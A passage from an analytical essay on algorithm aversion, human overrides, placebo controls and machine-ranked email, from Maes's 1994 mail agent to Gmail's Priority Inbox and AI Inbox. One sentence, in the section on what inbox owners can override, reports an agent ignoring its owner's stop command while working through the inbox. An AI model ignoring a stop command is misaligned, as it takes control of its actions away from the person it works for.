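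Participants could not tell from the screen which forecasts needed correcting. A forecast is badly wrong when a student does much better or worse than the nine facts suggest, and participants had only those nine facts. They also got no feedback along the way.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied what happened when merchants at a car parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. Firms usually allow such overrides because managers might have information that the tool lacks. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

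A plausible reason is that a new part has a short sales record, so the tool has little data, while a merchant may have heard from customers or know which cars will soon need the part. After a part has sold for years, its sales record contains most of what the merchant could add, but the merchant still has opinions about the part and can act on them. A firm that allowed overrides only for new products might keep the gains and avoid most of the losses.

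*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found more successful overrides at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarised hundreds of items from public records in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

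The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the workers saw and what they did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

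The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the agency introduced it, probably because staffing limits the number of investigations, but they chose differently. They investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

But they did not follow it blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than too high. Except among the highest scores, an exaggerated score made little difference to what they did.

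Agreement with a score does not prove that a decision was good, so the researchers also looked at what investigators found. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had recognised families who needed help. However, nobody visits a family after a worker declines a report, so if workers overlooked other families whose scores were too low, these figures would not include them.

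Overrides worked here and not for mature car parts because the call workers had correct information about the cases where the tool had gone wrong. They had heard the caller, and they could open the records that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later, who had always had a score to look at, would do as well.

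Whether people can correct a forecast also depends on why it is wrong. The hotline's scores were wrong because of a malfunction, which someone with the right records can detect. The worst maths forecasts were wrong because students are hard to predict, and even a careful person couldn't have spotted those errors in advance. The hotline study therefore shows that people can catch a broken tool, but not that they can improve on one that is working properly.

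Putting a person in charge does not guarantee that the machine's errors will be corrected, even when it is plainly wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and found that incorrect support affected their judgments. The call workers had the advantage of information that did not come through the tool.

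### Controls that do nothing

If a change of 2 percentiles is enough to win people over, a control that changes nothing might be too. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, tested this with social media feeds, where users struggle to tell whether a setting has worked. Their system had a slider that was supposed to make a Twitter feed show more popular or less popular posts. In one version, the slider put the posts in random order instead. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked.

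Users also found explanations for what they saw. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was random. When the researchers asked about the settings on real social media, they found that these had little effect on satisfaction. People relied on improvised methods, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found a much weaker effect. The researchers recruited 762 people from a random sample of American households and gave them a feed with a working slider, a fake one or none. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a further experiment with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

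Hsu and colleagues also tested whether people enjoy having a control available even if they never touch it, enjoy clicking on things, or prefer a shuffled feed because it is more varied. The results supported none of these explanations. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, which fits the explanation that they expected it to improve the feed and then saw what they expected. This differs slightly from the forecasting studies, where people chose the adjustable model before they had adjusted anything. The promise of control may be enough to get people to sign up, but they need to use that control to stay satisfied.

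Broader evidence also points against a strong illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, found that having a choice rarely makes people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improves their chances. The 2018 result probably shows that fake controls can please people, usually by a small amount, when nobody can check them.

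Many inbox settings have effects that nobody can check. If an owner tells an agent to "show fewer messages like this" and sees fewer the next day, the agent may have followed the instruction, or fewer such messages may have arrived. If an important message then goes missing, the owner may think they chose the wrong setting.

### What the owner of an inbox can override

An override can make people willing to use a system or let them correct its errors, and a control that is good at one may be useless for the other. Letting people adjust forecasts by at most 2 percentiles was enough to make them willing to use the system. To correct an error, a person has to see the case, know something about it that the system doesn't, and have enough power to change the result. A stop command corrects nothing if the agent ignores it, as one agent did while working through its owner's inbox.

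Owners, like the call workers, usually have the relevant knowledge. If an owner moves a message to the top because they met the sender last week and asked for the message, the change is probably an improvement.

People can override a tool's judgment only in cases they see. The call workers took every call, including those that the tool went on to score too low. If the county had let the tool drop low-scoring calls before anyone answered them, the workers would not have known those families existed and could not have used their knowledge to help. An agent that hides messages puts its owner in the same position. The owner can demote a shoe sale that the agent shows, but can't rescue a hidden job offer without knowing it arrived.

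This also biases an agent that learns from overrides. The agent that makes 5 false alarms and 1 miss a day makes 35 false alarms and 7 misses a week. Suppose its owner corrects every false alarm but finds out about only one miss in ten, when the sender gets in touch. The agent then receives 35 corrections for showing too much and, on average, 0.7 for showing too little. That is a ratio of 50 to 1, although its false alarms outnumber its misses by only 5 to 1. An agent that gave every correction equal weight would become much too strict. Its owner would see fewer false alarms each week and conclude that the corrections were working.

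Some controls do reach hidden mail. An owner can tell the agent to always show everything from a child's school, for example, and the instruction will apply to messages the owner has never seen. This is closer to process control than to outcome control, because the owner shapes the method instead of changing its results. It covers only what the owner can foresee, so the agent would show a note from the school but could still hide a job offer from a stranger. It may also do little to make people more willing to use the agent, since choosing what a model takes into account is the form of control that made no difference in Cheng and Chouldechova's experiments. A company that wants more users therefore has a better reason to let them reorder messages by hand than to offer standing instructions.

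## Jokes and news: whether a machine can know what matters to me

Questions about students' percentiles or bicycle rentals have the same right answer for everyone, but whether a message matters depends on who receives it. A recruiter's email may be junk to one person and important to another, and people may doubt that a machine can tell which it is for them. If so, aversion to algorithms should be stronger in matters of personal taste.

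### Friends, strangers and a joke recommender

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared people with a recommender system, a program that predicts what someone will like. They used jokes because it seems humans should be better at judging a sense of humour.

Cass Sunstein described one of their studies in a column for Valley News (2016), before the paper came out. Pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives, sat at separate computers and rated the same 12 jokes. They then swapped computers, and each saw their partner's ratings of four randomly chosen jokes and predicted their partner's ratings of the other eight.

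The recommender's only information about the person was the same four ratings. It used ratings from 454 people to estimate how a person's opinion of any four jokes relates to their opinion of the rest. For example, if people who enjoyed the first and fourth jokes usually disliked the ninth, it would predict a low rating for the ninth from anyone who enjoyed those two.

The recommender was right 61% of the time and the humans 57%, according to *It's No Joke* (2020), a summary of the research. If the task was to say which of two jokes a person preferred, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so neither did well. The recommender's lead was small, but 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years, which apparently helped them very little.

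People were still reluctant to rely on the recommender. Most preferred the jokes that humans recommended, according to *Recommendation as Generalization*, a later paper on recommender systems. Yeomans and colleagues found that this was partly because people think the way humans recommend is easier to understand. That belief is strange, since few people could explain how they guess what a friend will find funny.

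Sunstein and Gaffe likewise list joke recommendation under lack of understanding and trust. They put naming a child and finding a romantic partner in a separate category, tasks that people consider unsuitable for algorithms. A short explanation might win over inbox owners who don't understand how an agent sorts their mail, but probably not those who think the job is unsuitable for a machine. Explanation may not do much for either group, since the charts in the bicycle experiment explained a model completely and barely raised its use.

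The recommender's average score also doesn't show how its performance varies from person to person. It works by comparing a person with others, so it should do worst for people who are unlike anyone in its data. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites earlier research in which even strangers could outperform automated recommenders for users with atypical profiles. An agent that has learned mainly from other people's mail may likewise do badly for an owner with an unusual job or family.

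### Predicting one's own taste

For an inbox, the usual alternative to an agent is the owner's own judgment, not a friend's. People are much better at predicting their own taste than the joke studies might suggest.

In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a research lab. In 2023 and 2024, the site asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Members made 26,020 guesses, and in 551 cases they rated the film at least a day later. Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with the site's predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings.

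| Forecaster | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Trained recommender, all data combined | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Trained recommender, based on similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

To explain the members' advantage, Chen and colleagues divide a rating into four parts:

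rating = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generously the member rates films, τ is how well this film suits this member, and ε is noise, such as the member's mood that evening. A recommender with plenty of data can estimate q and μ well, but it can estimate τ only as far as past ratings reveal it. The member may have other information, such as having disliked the trailer or heard a friend praise the film. The members' guesses were better than the recommenders' at predicting the part of a rating that the film's and the member's averages did not explain.

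Members were less clearly ahead at ranking their own films. They beat MovieLens, but their lead over the trained recommenders could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better. Predicting a rating resembles judging relevance, because it concerns how much one item is worth, while ranking films resembles judging priority. If mail works like films, owners have a clearer advantage in deciding what matters at all than what comes first.

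So preferring one's own judgment is not always algorithm aversion. A MovieLens member who ignores the site's less accurate predictions is choosing sensibly.

But owners who sorted their own mail would have to look at every message, just as the members had to look at each film's title before guessing, so they would have delegated nothing. People also dislike being asked. MovieLens showed its question 3 million times, and members ignored it 98.8% of the time. When they did answer, their guess reduced squared error by 26%, even for a recommender that already had all the other data. An agent could therefore ask its owner about a few doubtful messages and sort the rest itself.

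The members' own mistakes are also hard to see in these figures. A member who wrongly expects to hate a film probably never watches it, so never gives the rating that would prove the guess wrong. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to guesses about films that were less likely to get a rating, and the members kept their lead. But this weighting can't correct for films that members had ruled out completely.

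### More weight for a machine's advice

The joke studies suggest that people resist algorithms in matters of taste. But *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite in several experiments, including two that seem to involve taste.

Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

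weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, then receives advice that he weighs 163. If the guesser stays at 143, the weight on advice is 0. If they switch to 163, it is 1. If they settle on 152, it is 9/20, or 0.45.

Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, an average of earlier participants' estimates. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, and both descriptions were true.

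| What participants estimated | Weight on an "algorithm's" advice | Weight on "people's" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photo | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the pop chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of decision making, to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, these researchers expected people to give 0.14 more weight to human advice, but people gave about 0.11 more weight to the algorithm's advice.

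The preference for algorithms shrank when people could rely on themselves instead. In another experiment, 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus in the airline task from the 2015 studies. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. None had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and neither had the people most willing to use the model in the 2015 studies.

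Appreciation of the algorithm disappeared among experts. Seventy national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the general public, gave little weight to advice from either source. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice and made more accurate forecasts than the professionals. The owner of an inbox is an expert on their own mail, and their alternative to the agent is their own judgment, so owners will probably show much less appreciation than the people in the table.

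People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, the human advice was one randomly chosen participant's estimate, and the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 participants' estimates. People do best by averaging their own guess with one other person's, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5, but they should adopt an average of 314 guesses almost entirely, which is a weight of about 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24, which was 0.26 too low, and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, which was about 0.66 too low.

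These results are compatible with the joke studies. Participants in the dating experiment predicted the taste of a stranger, Julia or Mike, whom they knew only from a short description. The human advice came from 48 people who didn't know Julia or Mike either, so the algorithm was never compared with a close friend. Logg and colleagues say it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer a close friend's advice in matters of personal taste. People seem to reject algorithms when someone can claim to know the person concerned, which isn't the case in every subjective task.

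### Tasks that seem to need tailoring

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain the conflicting findings with a capability–personalization framework. It predicts that people will prefer AI to humans only if they see AI as more capable at the task and don't think the task needs tailoring to the individual.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a meta-analysis that tested this framework by pooling the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated each task on whether it seemed to suit AI and whether it seemed to need tailoring. Predicting a product's sales, for example, seemed to suit AI and need no tailoring. Recommending films seemed to need tailoring, so the framework predicts that people will resist AI recommendations even if they are as good as a person's.

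The table shows the results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between people's average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means people preferred AI. The columns come from three checks on the main analysis.

| Does AI seem capable? | Does the task seem to need tailoring? | Tasks divided at the median ratings | Eight outliers removed | Lower-quality studies removed |
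|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| No | Yes | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| No | No | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

These effects are modest. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 56% of the time. For a d of −0.36, the figure is about 40%.

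Only the first row is positive, as the framework predicts. But people were most averse to AI when it seemed less capable and the task needed no tailoring, so the effects of the two objections aren't simply additive. Studies also varied a lot within each row. In the version divided at the median, the researchers expected 80% of studies similar to those in the first row to find an effect between −0.26 and 0.66, so even a task that should suit AI can produce aversion.

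Qin and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much they involved logical reasoning or emotion. Neither predicted well when people would prefer AI. This supports the idea that a task's subjectivity alone does not cause aversion to AI, and that people resist AI when they want someone to consider their particular circumstances.

Deciding which of a person's messages come first seems to need a lot of tailoring. The framework therefore predicts that owners will resist an agent's priority judgments even if they believe the agent is good at them. People may also differ on whether a task seems to need tailoring. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work for a machine, while applicants find it very personal. An owner might happily let an agent sort job applications but be offended to learn that someone else's agent had hidden the owner's own application.

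### Whether the aversion is fading

The newest articles in that meta-analysis date from 2022, before personal agents like Muse existed. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people were slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21), but this aversion had weakened over time and was close to zero in the most recent years.

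The change was clearest in people's judgments of how competent AI is, which corresponds to the first of Qin's two questions. It is less clear whether people have also stopped caring about tailoring. If they still care, better AI will win them over for impersonal tasks, but they will remain reluctant to let it rank their mail. An average near zero could also hide that people favor AI for some tasks and are averse to it for others.

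Zehnle and colleagues also argue that aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Effects were smaller in more realistic studies, and they depended on what the researchers called the AI. People responded worst to robots and other AI with a body, and better to AI assistants or plain algorithms. Someone asked to imagine being treated by "a robot" may object, but then use a good sorting tool without thinking about what to call it.

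In *Vis Ex Machina* (2021), a study of recommended data charts, most participants said they preferred recommendations from humans, but in practice it made no difference to them whether a human or an algorithm had recommended a chart. In the terms used for personal agents, this is a gap between reported trust and reliance.

In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider found that both a heavier workload and a better algorithm made people more willing to follow the algorithm's advice. Participants recommended jokes to a queue of simulated customers. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and had to choose one of eight others, and they could press a button to use the algorithm's choice. In the busiest version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, and participants earned more for serving customers quickly.

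The jokes were for strangers, so this is weaker evidence about people's own mail, but it fits the idea that a busy owner may rely on an agent without trusting it. Such an owner would appear averse to the agent in a survey but satisfied with it in the company's usage figures.

People can also follow recommendations too readily. In five experiments, *Algorithm Overdependence* found that consumers gave in to even inferior recommendations from algorithms because they believed the algorithms had more expertise. So personal taste doesn't always protect people from overtrust. Someone who is unsure what they want may be especially ready to believe that a machine has worked it out.

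### Editors and algorithms

News readers have had years to compare stories chosen by people with stories chosen by machines. A newspaper editor chooses one front page for everybody, while a news app can choose stories for each reader based on what they have opened before.

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences every year. Its surveys have found slightly more support for automatic selection based on a reader's own past reading than for selection by editors and journalists. Readers have been less keen on automatic selection based on what their friends read.

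People rated the algorithm above the human editor for news, even though news depends on personal interests. This need not contradict the framework, because the algorithm tailors the news to each reader and the editor doesn't. People also liked the algorithm less when it used their friends' reading instead of their own. They may prefer whichever option seems to know them better, which was the friend for jokes and the algorithm for news.

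The surveys measured attitudes, so they don't show how many people rely on an algorithm without checking the news elsewhere. Missing a news story is also less serious than missing a message. Someone whose app hides an election result will hear about it from a colleague or see it on television, but if an agent hides a landlord's message, the tenant may not learn of it any other way.

### An agent that has read years of mail

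A new personal agent starts with no information about its owner, and the framework predicts that the owner will be reluctant to let it set priorities. But the owner may then give it access to ten years of mail, more than most secretaries or spouses have read. The agent can learn that the owner answers one client within minutes and always opens messages from a daughter's school. After a few months, it may no longer seem impersonal to the owner.

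The evidence on tailoring fits two explanations of people's reluctance. People may think that some tasks should be left to humans, in which case they will stay reluctant however much the agent learns. Or they may only doubt that a machine can take account of them as individuals, and their reluctance should fade as the agent shows that it can. An experiment could test this by telling some people that an agent has read one week of their mail and others that it has read ten years of it, then showing both groups the same ranking. The news surveys favour the second explanation only weakly, because respondents were comparing the algorithm with editors who knew nothing about them.

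If the second reading is right, owners will trust an agent more as it seems to know them better, but an agent can seem personal without being accurate. If it mentions the daughter's name when explaining a ranking, it will look well informed regardless of what it has hidden.

Even a complete record of past mail shows only what the owner used to care about. In the MovieLens study, members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace their guess about the film in question. An owner might delete recruiters' emails unread for ten years and then decide one night to look for a new job. An agent that had studied those ten years would have excellent evidence for hiding the next recruiter's email, and an owner who felt that the agent knew them would have little reason to check.

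## Mail that is ranked by machine: from the 1994 MIT agent to Gmail's AI Inbox

Programs that learn what matters to people by watching them handle their mail are more than thirty years old. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, described one in a 1994 article on agents that reduce information overload. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, the agent could prioritise, delete, forward, sort and archive messages. MIT News reported in 1995 that Maxims, a mail agent from the lab, worked with the mail program Eudora and could rank messages by sender.

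### An agent that learns by watching

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) explained how the agent learned. The agent stored everything its owner did with a message, along with a description of the message: its sender and recipients, the words in its subject line, and whether the owner had read or answered it. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar stored messages, perhaps five of them, and predicted that the owner would do the same with the new one. Before this agent, people who wanted a program to sort their mail usually had to write the rules themselves and rewrite them as their habits changed.

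The agent judged how similar messages were by comparing their features, giving more weight to those that had best predicted the owner's actions. For example, if the owner filed everything from one mailing list in the same folder, the agent would give the sender more weight for those messages.

The agent also calculated its confidence in each prediction:

confidence = (1 − (dₚ/nₚ) / (dₒ/nₒ)) × n/N

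Here nₚ is the number of similar messages that led to the predicted action, and dₚ is the distance to the closest of them. The corresponding figures for messages that led to any other action are nₒ and dₒ. N is how many messages the agent looks for, and n is how many it finds that are similar enough.

For example, an agent looks for five messages similar to a new one but finds only two. The owner filed one, at a distance of 0.2, and deleted the other, at a distance of 0.8. The agent predicts filing with a confidence of (1 − 0.2/0.8) × 2/5, or 0.30. A month later, it finds five similar messages, four filed and one deleted. If the closest distances are the same, its confidence rises to (1 − (0.2/4)/0.8) × 5/5, or 0.94.

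The owner set two confidence thresholds for each action. The agent suggested the action when its confidence passed the "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking when it passed the higher "do-it" threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the agent in the example would do nothing at first, but after a month it would file the message by itself. The owner could require more confidence for actions that were hard to undo. If the do-it threshold for deletion were 0.98, an agent that was 94% confident would still ask before deleting a message.

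Owners could also teach the agent directly, for instance by dragging an imaginary message from a particular sender into a folder. The agent used rejected suggestions as feedback, as well as any difference between the order in which it listed messages and the order in which the owner read them.

Maes and Kozierok expected trust to grow along with the agent's abilities. An agent that was sophisticated and independent from the start would probably make people feel they had lost control. Their agent started out knowing almost nothing, which gave its owner time to learn how it made decisions. It could also explain a suggestion by pointing to earlier messages the owner had handled the same way.

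Their evidence was thin, since they had tested the mail agent only on simulated users, and their most detailed results came from seven agents that handled several months' worth of simulated meeting requests. In those tests, the agents' confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones. A threshold can separate good predictions from bad ones only if the agent is more confident in the good ones.

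Setting thresholds by how hard an action is to undo also ignores how easy a mistake is to miss. Most owners would give archiving a low do-it threshold because it is easy to undo, but they could easily overlook a wrongly archived message. The agent listed its automatic actions so that the owner could find such mistakes. It added an action to its examples only after the owner had approved it, so an owner who stopped reading the list would also stop teaching the agent.

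### Maes and Shneiderman on control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had spent years promoting a different approach, which he named "direct manipulation" in 1982. In such an interface, people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. In 1997 he debated Maes at two conferences, and a magazine published excerpts as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

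Shneiderman wanted to show people everything and let them narrow it down. His FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots on one screen, and users could filter them with sliders. On a similar display of 4,700 cases of young offenders, people noticed odd lines, which turned out to be drug arrests from one county on one day. He doubted anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a human eye can pick up.

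His main objection was that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer. He argued that people can take responsibility for what they do with a system when they understand and control it. He added that pilots and nuclear plant operators switch off automation when they can't predict what it will do.

Maes replied that people with too much to do have to delegate. She compared using an agent to taking her car to a mechanic. She gives up control over the details of the repair, and doesn't mind as long as the mechanic does the job reasonably well and saves her time. She said users would still need to understand what the agent did and be able to bypass it, and that they should be responsible for its actions because they had delegated the task. In a 1995 interview quoted in Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she had already predicted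 that people would question who was responsible for an agent's actions.

The comparison to a mechanic fits an agent that answers mail better than one that hides it, because a driver finds out about a failed repair when the car won't start, while a user may never notice that a message was hidden.

When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes said she worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as an agent suggesting the wrong web page. Missing a good web page usually does little harm either, but in mail, missing an important message can do far more harm than flagging an unimportant one.

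By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes had moved closer together. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive algorithms could work below the surface if what users saw stayed predictable. Maes imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like. The agent would judge which films deserved priority, but every film would stay on the screen, so a bad highlight would not hide any of them.

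### The cost of waiting

Maes let users choose their own thresholds, but most people would struggle to say whether they wanted 0.8 or 0.9. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999), a Microsoft Research paper, proposed calculating when to interrupt the user with a message. The system interrupts when the expected harm from delay exceeds the harm from the interruption. Both depend on the situation, so the system has to estimate them from the message and from what the user is doing.

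*Methods for display, notification, and interaction with prioritized messages*, a patent by Horvitz and Jacobs (2006), describes a system that assigns each message a priority using a classifier, a program that learns categories from examples. The system then compares the expected loss if the user doesn't review the message with the expected loss from alerting the user at that moment. A related patent, *Method for automatically assigning priorities to documents and messages*, defines urgency as the expected loss from delayed review.

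In a simple version of the rule, the owner will next look at the inbox in t hours, and the message is urgent with probability p. Each hour of delay causes a loss of H if the message is urgent and L if it is not.

expected cost of delay = t × (pH + (1 − p)L)

Suppose the owner will next check mail in two hours, and each hour of delay does 10 units of harm if a message is urgent and 0.1 if it isn't. The expected harm from waiting is 2 × (2 + 0.08), or 4.16 units, for a message with a 20% chance of being urgent, and 2 × (1 + 0.09), or 2.18 units, for one with a 10% chance. If an interruption does 3 units of harm, the agent should interrupt the owner for the first message and let the second wait.

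The break-even probability in this case is about 14%, but it changes a lot with the time until the owner's next look:

| Time until the owner looks anyway | Chance of urgency that justifies an interruption |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60% |
| 2 hours | 14% |
| 8 hours | 3% |

An agent that follows this rule can look inconsistent. It might interrupt the owner for a client's message on Monday and hold back a similar one on Tuesday because the owner was about to check the inbox anyway. An owner who doesn't know the reason could easily take this for a mistake.

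The rule also produces many false alarms by design. If the agent interrupts for messages that have a 20% chance of being urgent, four out of five of those interruptions will be false alarms. Each was still the right decision under the rule, but owners may not see it that way. In the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues, people acted on only about a third of the alerts from an aid that often gave false alarms. Alerts lose their value if owners start ignoring them, and the simple rule doesn't account for this.

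The agent also has to estimate how much harm a delay or an interruption does. If an hour's delay to an urgent message does 20 units of harm rather than the estimated 10, the break-even probability in the two-hour case falls from 14% to 7%. Two agents could give every message the same probability of being urgent and still interrupt at different times. Owners who complain about an agent's judgment may be objecting to the value it puts on their time.

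### Gmail's Priority Inbox

Google brought machine ranking to a mass audience on 30 August 2010 with Priority Inbox. Google engineer Douglas Aberdeen (2010) wrote in *Email overload?* that people at the company received hundreds and sometimes thousands of messages a day. Gmail already moved junk into a spam folder, and Priority Inbox was for the remaining mail, much of which was legitimate but unimportant. It divided the inbox into sections, such as important and unread messages, starred messages and "everything else", as described in eWeek's *Google Makes Gmail Priority Inbox Faster, Smarter*.

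*The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, defined a message's importance as the probability that the user would act on it, for example by opening or answering it. Gmail ranked messages by this probability. Because importance is personal, Google trained a separate statistical model for each user and updated it as often as possible. Each message's score combined weights learned from all users with weights learned from that user alone, so the feature could work from the first day and improve later.

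This definition is much easier to apply than the Microsoft rule, because Google can record whether someone opens a message but not how much a delay harms them. But it can rank a message people are sure to open, such as a joke from a friend, above a tax notice they would rather put off.

Gmail also needs a threshold for labelling messages as important. People differ in how much mail they want above it, so Gmail gave each user their own threshold and shifted it when the user kept correcting labels in the same direction. Gmail's users only had to mark messages as important or unimportant, whereas users of Maes's agent had to choose the threshold number themselves.

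MarketingSherpa's *Email Deliverability*, a marketing blog's account of the Google paper, reports an accuracy of about 80%, give or take 5 points, and a false negative rate three to four times the false positive rate. A false negative usually means an important message that the system failed to mark. If Google used the term that way, Gmail mostly erred by missing important mail, and Google had set the threshold to show too little rather than too much, as one would expect from a designer who hears more complaints about false alarms. The blog read the figures the opposite way, as evidence that Gmail mostly erred by promoting unimportant mail.

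These figures allow a rough estimate of what users experienced. In an inbox where 10 of 100 messages matter, a system that is 80% accurate makes 20 mistakes. If its miss rate is three to four times its false-alarm rate, it leaves five or six of the 10 important messages in the lower section and puts 14 or 15 unimportant ones in the upper section. These error rates would be terrible for an agent that hid mail, because it would hide at least half of the important messages.

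Even the 80% may be slightly too high. A user who never scrolls down to a message in the lower section takes no action on it, so the model appears to have been right. The model may also learn from this to rank similar messages low.

Google employees with Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading email than those without it, and 13% less time reading unimportant email. In December 2010, Google's *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported that among the public, typical users of the feature spent 15% less time reading email than Gmail users without it. For someone who reads email for an hour a day, 6% is just under four minutes and 15% is nine. Members of the public chose whether to turn the feature on, so some of the 15% difference may come from who chose it.

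Users had also asked why Gmail considered certain messages important, and from December they could see a reason by hovering over the importance marker.

### Why reordering asks for less trust than hiding

Under the cost-of-delay rule, an owner risks more when an agent hides a message than when it puts the message in the lower section. Suppose the owner reads the lower section at the end of the day, on average eight hours after a message arrives. If the agent hid the message instead, the owner would learn of it only when the sender called, perhaps five days (120 hours) later, a delay 15 times as long.

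Suppose each hour's delay to an urgent message does 10 units of harm, and delaying other mail does none. If moving a message to the lower section delays it by 8 hours, and it has a 1% chance of being urgent, the expected harm is 8 × 0.01 × 10, or 0.8 units. Hiding a message delays it 15 times as long, so to be as safe, the chance of urgency has to be 15 times smaller, or about 1 in 1,500. Real harm doesn't grow so steadily, since missing a deadline by one day may be as bad as missing it by five. Even so, hiding a message can require a more accurate agent than moving it down.

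Reordering mail also lets owners gather evidence before they trust the agent, while hiding mail requires them to trust it first. In the first week, they can read everything and see whether the important messages are near the top. If they find one near the bottom, they can correct that miss as easily as a false alarm.

This advantage lasts only as long as people look at the lower section. Google's employees also became more confident about deleting email when they used Priority Inbox. If they deleted the lower section unread, they were using a priority judgment as a relevance judgment. People may start doing this gradually, without deciding that 80% is good enough.

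### AI Inbox and opting in

In January 2026 Google went beyond ranking mail in Gmail by adding AI overviews, which answer questions about an inbox, and a feature that drafts replies for the user to send, edit or ignore. It also offered AI Inbox, which is meant to clear away clutter. In *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Blake Barnes, Gmail's head of product, described AI Inbox as the "furthest out there" in difficulty.

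Barnes divides Gmail's 3 billion users into three groups: enthusiasts who will take risks to try something new, cautious people who aren't sure what they want from AI, and practical people who want it to solve a particular problem. To suit all of them, he plans to let the software do more in stages. Now it suggests replies and the user decides what to send. Later it will suggest actions for the user to approve, and eventually users will be able to tell it to answer certain kinds of email automatically.

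This resembles Maes's progression from telling to doing, except that in her design the owner set the confidence level at which the agent moved from one to the other. In Google's plan, the company decides when the software is ready for each stage, and users decide whether to take part. Barnes said handing control to an AI assistant would always be a choice, and called features such as connecting "personal intelligence" to Google's Gemini app "totally opt-in".

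Opting in protects people who don't want a feature, but it gives them little help in judging whether the feature works, because they choose before they have seen it sort any of their mail. Enthusiasts will probably opt in first. Even if they are happy with the feature, cautious users might not be, since Barnes describes the enthusiasts as minding risk less. In the adjustable-forecast experiments, people were more willing to use a model when they could make small changes to its output, so a cautious user might prefer a ranking they can edit to an on-off switch.

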